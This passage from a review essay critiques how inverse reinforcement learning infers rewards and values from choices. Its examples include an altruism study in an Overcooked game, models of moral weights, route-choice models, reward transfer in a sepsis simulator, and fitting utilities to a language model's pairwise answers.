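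Participants behaved more as if they were considering each guest's total enjoyment across both rounds than as if they were treating the rounds separately. When Gates and colleagues added up the enjoyment from both rounds, concern for the worse-off guest best described 87 per cent of those who served two drinks. When they treated the rounds separately, the figures were 58 per cent for the first drink and 46 per cent for the second. But they estimated the weights again for this experiment. A stricter test would have used the weights from the single-drink task and specified in advance whether they applied to each round or to the sum.

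### Altruism learned from a cooking game

In *Culturally-attuned AI*, Oliveira, Li and colleagues (2025) wanted a machine to learn how altruistic a group of people is by watching them, and then to act accordingly in situations the group had not faced. They recruited 300 adults in the United States, 190 who identified as White and 110 as Latino, to play a simplified version of the video game Overcooked. Each player had 60 seconds to cook and deliver as many onion soups as possible. A second cook had to walk further for onions and signalled for help. Players did not know that this cook was a computer program. They could leave an onion for it on a bridge between the two kitchens, but this took time away from making their own soups.

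In the first round, Latino participants shared an average of 0.24 onions per soup delivered and White participants shared 0.14. The difference was statistically significant but smaller than the variation within each group, where the standard deviations were 0.28 and 0.21. The groups also differed in gender balance, with women making up about 78 per cent of the White participants and 52 per cent of the Latino participants. Oliveira and colleagues mention gender and political leaning as other influences on how people played.

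The researchers fitted a separate reward function to each group's first round. Each function was a small neural network that took as input 18 numbers describing the state of the game, such as the player's position and whether the other cook had an onion. Restricting the reward to these inputs lets it apply to a new kitchen. However, the researchers adjusted the choice of inputs based on training results, so they did not completely fix this constraint before seeing the data.

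They then calculated how rewarding sharing was relative to cooking in six kitchens with different layouts. In all six, the reward function learned from Latino participants favoured sharing more than the other one did. But no people played in those kitchens, so the result only compares the two reward functions and doesn't test whether they predict behaviour.

Oliveira and colleagues then used a game about money. At each step, a program with a regular income could keep its savings or donate one unit to a poorer program. The researchers matched the features of the two games by hand, treating "other agent has onion" as "other agent has the resource" and onions in one's own pot as having the resource oneself. The program received a reward of 1 for having money and a penalty of 1 for running out. Its reward for the other agent having money was 0.27 when learned from Latino participants and 0.08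 when learned from White participants. The program using the value learned from Latino participants donated more often.

This result is unsurprising, because a larger weight on the other agent is a reason to donate. The prediction that matters is how often people from each group would donate, which Oliveira and colleagues leave for future research. Some of the model's predictions also look doubtful in advance. The reward depends only on whether a balance is above zero, so having 30 units is no better at that moment than having 1. Even a slight concern for the other agent could then justify giving money away whenever one's own balance is comfortable.

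The original experiment included a test with real people. In the second round, the players swapped sides. A randomly chosen half played with a program that gave them onions, and the other half played with one that never did. Everyone returned to the original kitchen for the third round. Players who had received help now shared significantly more than in the first round, while the others shared about as much as before. The reward learned from the first round has no input for having received help, so it predicts no change for either half. That prediction would have been right on average for the players who got no help and wrong for those who did. Adding such an input might fix the model, but the revised model would also need to be tested.

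Self-interest also predicts behaviour poorly here, at least if it means wanting a high score, because a player who cares only about the score never shares. But Oliveira and colleagues paid participants for taking part, not for soups, so participants lost no money by sharing. Some may have shared because they felt they should answer a request, or because they found cooking dull. The learned reward would fit these players as well as it fits altruists, and would wrongly predict that they will give money to a stranger who hasn't asked.

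### Learning how people weigh others' interests

A list of moral principles can make a reward apply to people the observer has never seen. Kleiman-Weiner, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2017), in *Learning a commonsense moral theory*, propose that children learn morality by inferring how much weight adults give to six relationships: oneself, kin, one's own group, all people, people with whom one exchanges favours, and members of a wider cooperative community. In their model, the value that person i places on the welfare of person j is

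v(i, j) = h(i, j) + the sum of i's weights on the relationships that hold between i and j,

where h(i, j) is a personal attachment that the principles don't explain. The person then acts on a mixture of her own welfare and the weighted welfare of others, and chooses by softmax.

Suppose a woman gives a weight of 0.3 to kin, 0.2 to her own group and 0.1 to all people. If she has no attachments to them and has exchanged no favours with them, she values a newly discovered cousin from her group at 0.6 and a stranger from outside it at 0.1. An observer who has inferred her weights can predict whom she will help before she meets either of them. If the attachment terms are unconstrained, the observer can predict nothing, because v(i, j) can take any value.

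Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues tested the method on a simulated society of 20 people. Describing how much each person values each of the others separately takes 380 numbers, one for each ordered pair. The principles need only five free weights per person, or 100 in all, since each person's six weights add up to 1. But the learner also has to infer which of the 190 possible pairs exchange favours. If someone helps a stranger for no apparent reason, the learner can always infer an unobserved friendship between them. The model makes this inference less likely by giving such friendships a low prior probability.

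In the simulations, the learner observed 500, 1,000 or 2,000 choices, mostly by its own family and group. It soon inferred accurately how much weight they gave each of the six principles, but remained uncertain about the other group. Every choice involved a new combination of people and stakes, so the learner could not succeed by memorising answers. However, the simulated people followed the same model that the learner used to interpret them. The simulations therefore show that the learner can recover the weights if people reason from these six principles, but they don't test whether people do. A learner with a different list of principles could have succeeded in a simulation built around that list.

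In the second half of their theory, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues use the attachment term to suggest that people adjust their principles to match their feelings about individuals. In one example, a father with homophobic views learns that his child is gay. He values the child far more than his principles imply, so he comes to give less weight to group membership and more to people in general. This makes the attachment testable, since a stronger attachment to one person should lead him to treat strangers from the same group better.

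The prediction can fail, but the theory can accommodate a failure. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues allow that the father might instead decide his child is an exception, or that his feelings for the child might weaken. To test the theory, the modeller would have to say beforehand when each of these happens. It would also help to measure the father's attachment separately, perhaps by what he gives up for his child, before checking how he treats anyone else.

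Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the value systems of agents with preference-based and inverse reinforcement learning*, start from a list of named values instead of relationships. Each value has its own reward function, which specifies what the value means in practice, and an agent's total reward is a weighted sum of these functions. Their algorithms learn the functions and the weights from demonstrations and from comparisons between pairs of behaviours. They test the method in two simulations, one about firefighters and one about routes through a road network modelled on Shanghai's.

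If a modeller uses only an agent's choices to learn both what each value means and how much the agent cares about it, they can redefine "safety" to account for whatever the other values leave unexplained, just as a free fairness term does. Separate evidence about each value can prevent this. For instance, people could say which of two routes is safer, regardless of which they would take, and the modeller could then hold that meaning fixed while estimating how much a driver cares about safety.

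Even with fixed meanings, the weights may remain ambiguous, and Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues note that correlations between values complicate the road example. Suppose speed and low emissions give the same score to every route in the data. A driver with weights of 0.8 and 0.2 then behaves exactly like one with weights of 0.2 and 0.8. No number of held-out trips on the old routes would distinguish the two drivers, but a new motorway that is fast and increases emissions would.

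### Taking a reward to a new environment

Models of route choice are much larger than those in moral psychology. Rawat and Rust believe that the Google Maps reward function from Barnes and colleagues (2024) is the largest published application of inverse reinforcement learning. It has more than three parameters for every trip in its data, although each trip contains many choices of road. The reported improvement in route quality is good evidence that the model is useful for recommending routes. It doesn't show whether the same reward would predict how drivers respond to a new toll or a closed bridge, or whether an apparent taste for scenery is really a taste for something else about scenic roads.

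Tran and colleagues, whose review covers work up to August 2026, find that transport studies still provide limited evidence on how well models transfer to other road networks or predict responses to actual interventions. They warn that a model that predicts the next road accurately may, when a road closes, produce routes that never reach the destination or take implausible detours. If a closure moves thousands of drivers to other roads, those roads also become slower, so predicting the drivers' routes requires a model of traffic as well as a reward, and a wrong forecast could come from an error in either.

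In a simulation, the true reward is known, so researchers can study how well an inferred reward transfers to a new environment. In *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Hao, van der Laan and colleagues (2026) used a simulator of patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, with 128 states and 8 combinations of treatments. A simulated expert treated patients in one environment. The researchers then changed how patients responded to treatment and used the reward inferred from the expert's choices to plan treatments in the new environment.

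The usual method estimates the reward first and then plans with it, so errors in the estimate carry over into the plan. Hao and colleagues instead solve the equations for both environments together. They prove that this removes the main effect of failing to solve the first environment's equations exactly, but it does not remove errors in the estimated transition probabilities. They also tested a third method, which starts from the usual method's result and learns a correction using both environments. The table shows results with 2,500 expert episodes. Regret is how much worse the resulting policy is than the best one, and the other columns are mean squared errors.

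| Method | Regret | Error in the values of states in the new environment | Error in the inferred reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate the reward, then plan | 0.171 | 83.4 | 5.6 |
| Solve both together | 0.168 | 6.7 | 4.8 |
| Correct the usual answer | 0.168 | 6.4 | 18.6 |

Solving both together reduced the error in the values by more than 90 per cent but reduced regret by less than 2 per cent. The third method had the same regret as the second, although the error in its reward was almost four times as large. So a reward can lead to good decisions in an environment it was not fitted to and still be a poor estimate of the true reward.

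Hao and colleagues attribute the third method's inaccurate rewards to errors in the estimated value of giving no treatment. They calculate the reward for every other action by comparison with that one, so these errors affect all the other rewards.

These experiments show how well the methods work when their assumptions hold. The same reward applies in both environments, the expert chooses by softmax, and the researchers know the reward for giving no treatment. The last assumption could fail for a real doctor, who might hate to stand by while a patient gets worse. All three methods infer a reward, so the comparison doesn't show how well copying the expert's treatments would have worked.

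### Inferring a language model's utilities

A fair test of a language model's preferences could use the same design. A researcher would ask the language model to choose between many pairs of outcomes, infer a utility for each outcome, and predict its choices on pairs held out from the fitting. With 100 outcomes, there are 4,950 pairs but only 99 independent utility differences to estimate. A softmax model therefore places 4,851 restrictions on the choice probabilities, so accurate predictions on the held-out pairs would be evidence that one set of utilities describes the language model's choices.

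Accurate predictions might still not mean that the utilities describe the outcomes. Suppose a language model chooses outcome A over outcome B 90 per cent of the time when A comes first in the question, but 60 per cent of the time when A comes second. The log-odds of choosing A are about 2.2 and 0.4. If coming first adds a fixed amount to an outcome's log-odds, that amount is 0.9 and the utility difference between A and B is 1.3. A researcher who always listed A first would estimate the difference as 2.2, and would still predict the answers to further questions in that format very well.

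In a similar test, the researcher estimates utilities from one description of each outcome and then predicts choices between paraphrased descriptions. If the predictions fail, giving each wording its own utility would fit the choices only by adding free terms. The inferred utilities can also be compared with survey responses. If people's answers predict the language model's choices equally well, those choices can't show whether the model pursues the outcomes or only reproduces what people usually say about them. A task that requires the model to act on the same trade-off, not just answer a question about it, would provide better evidence.

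### The same choices for different reasons

A reward that accurately predicts new choices may still misdescribe why people make them. In the maze experiments of Shah and colleagues, the method that best predicted an optimal agent's actions inferred almost worthless rewards. The drinks experiment shows a milder version of this problem. Participants who chose for two strangers tended to explain their choices with words like "fair" and "equal". In the version where the chooser was one of the guests but didn't know which, one participant wrote, "I don't know what guest I am so I made the safest choice."

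That participant was protecting themselves from a bad drink. Someone else might choose the same drink out of concern for the other guest, and the model would assign both participants a high weight on the worse-off guest. Its predictions could be equally accurate for both participants as long as they stayed in that version of the task.

A further experiment could separate caution from fairness. Participants would choose between drinks that affect nobody else, each giving them an even chance of either of its two enjoyment levels. If people choose the same drinks as they did with another guest in the room, caution is enough to explain their choices. If they protect the lower number more when another guest might receive it, something about the other person matters to them. That could still be a wish to look fair to the researchers, particularly as participants give up nothing by choosing fairly.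 The next version might therefore make the choices anonymous and use real drinks.
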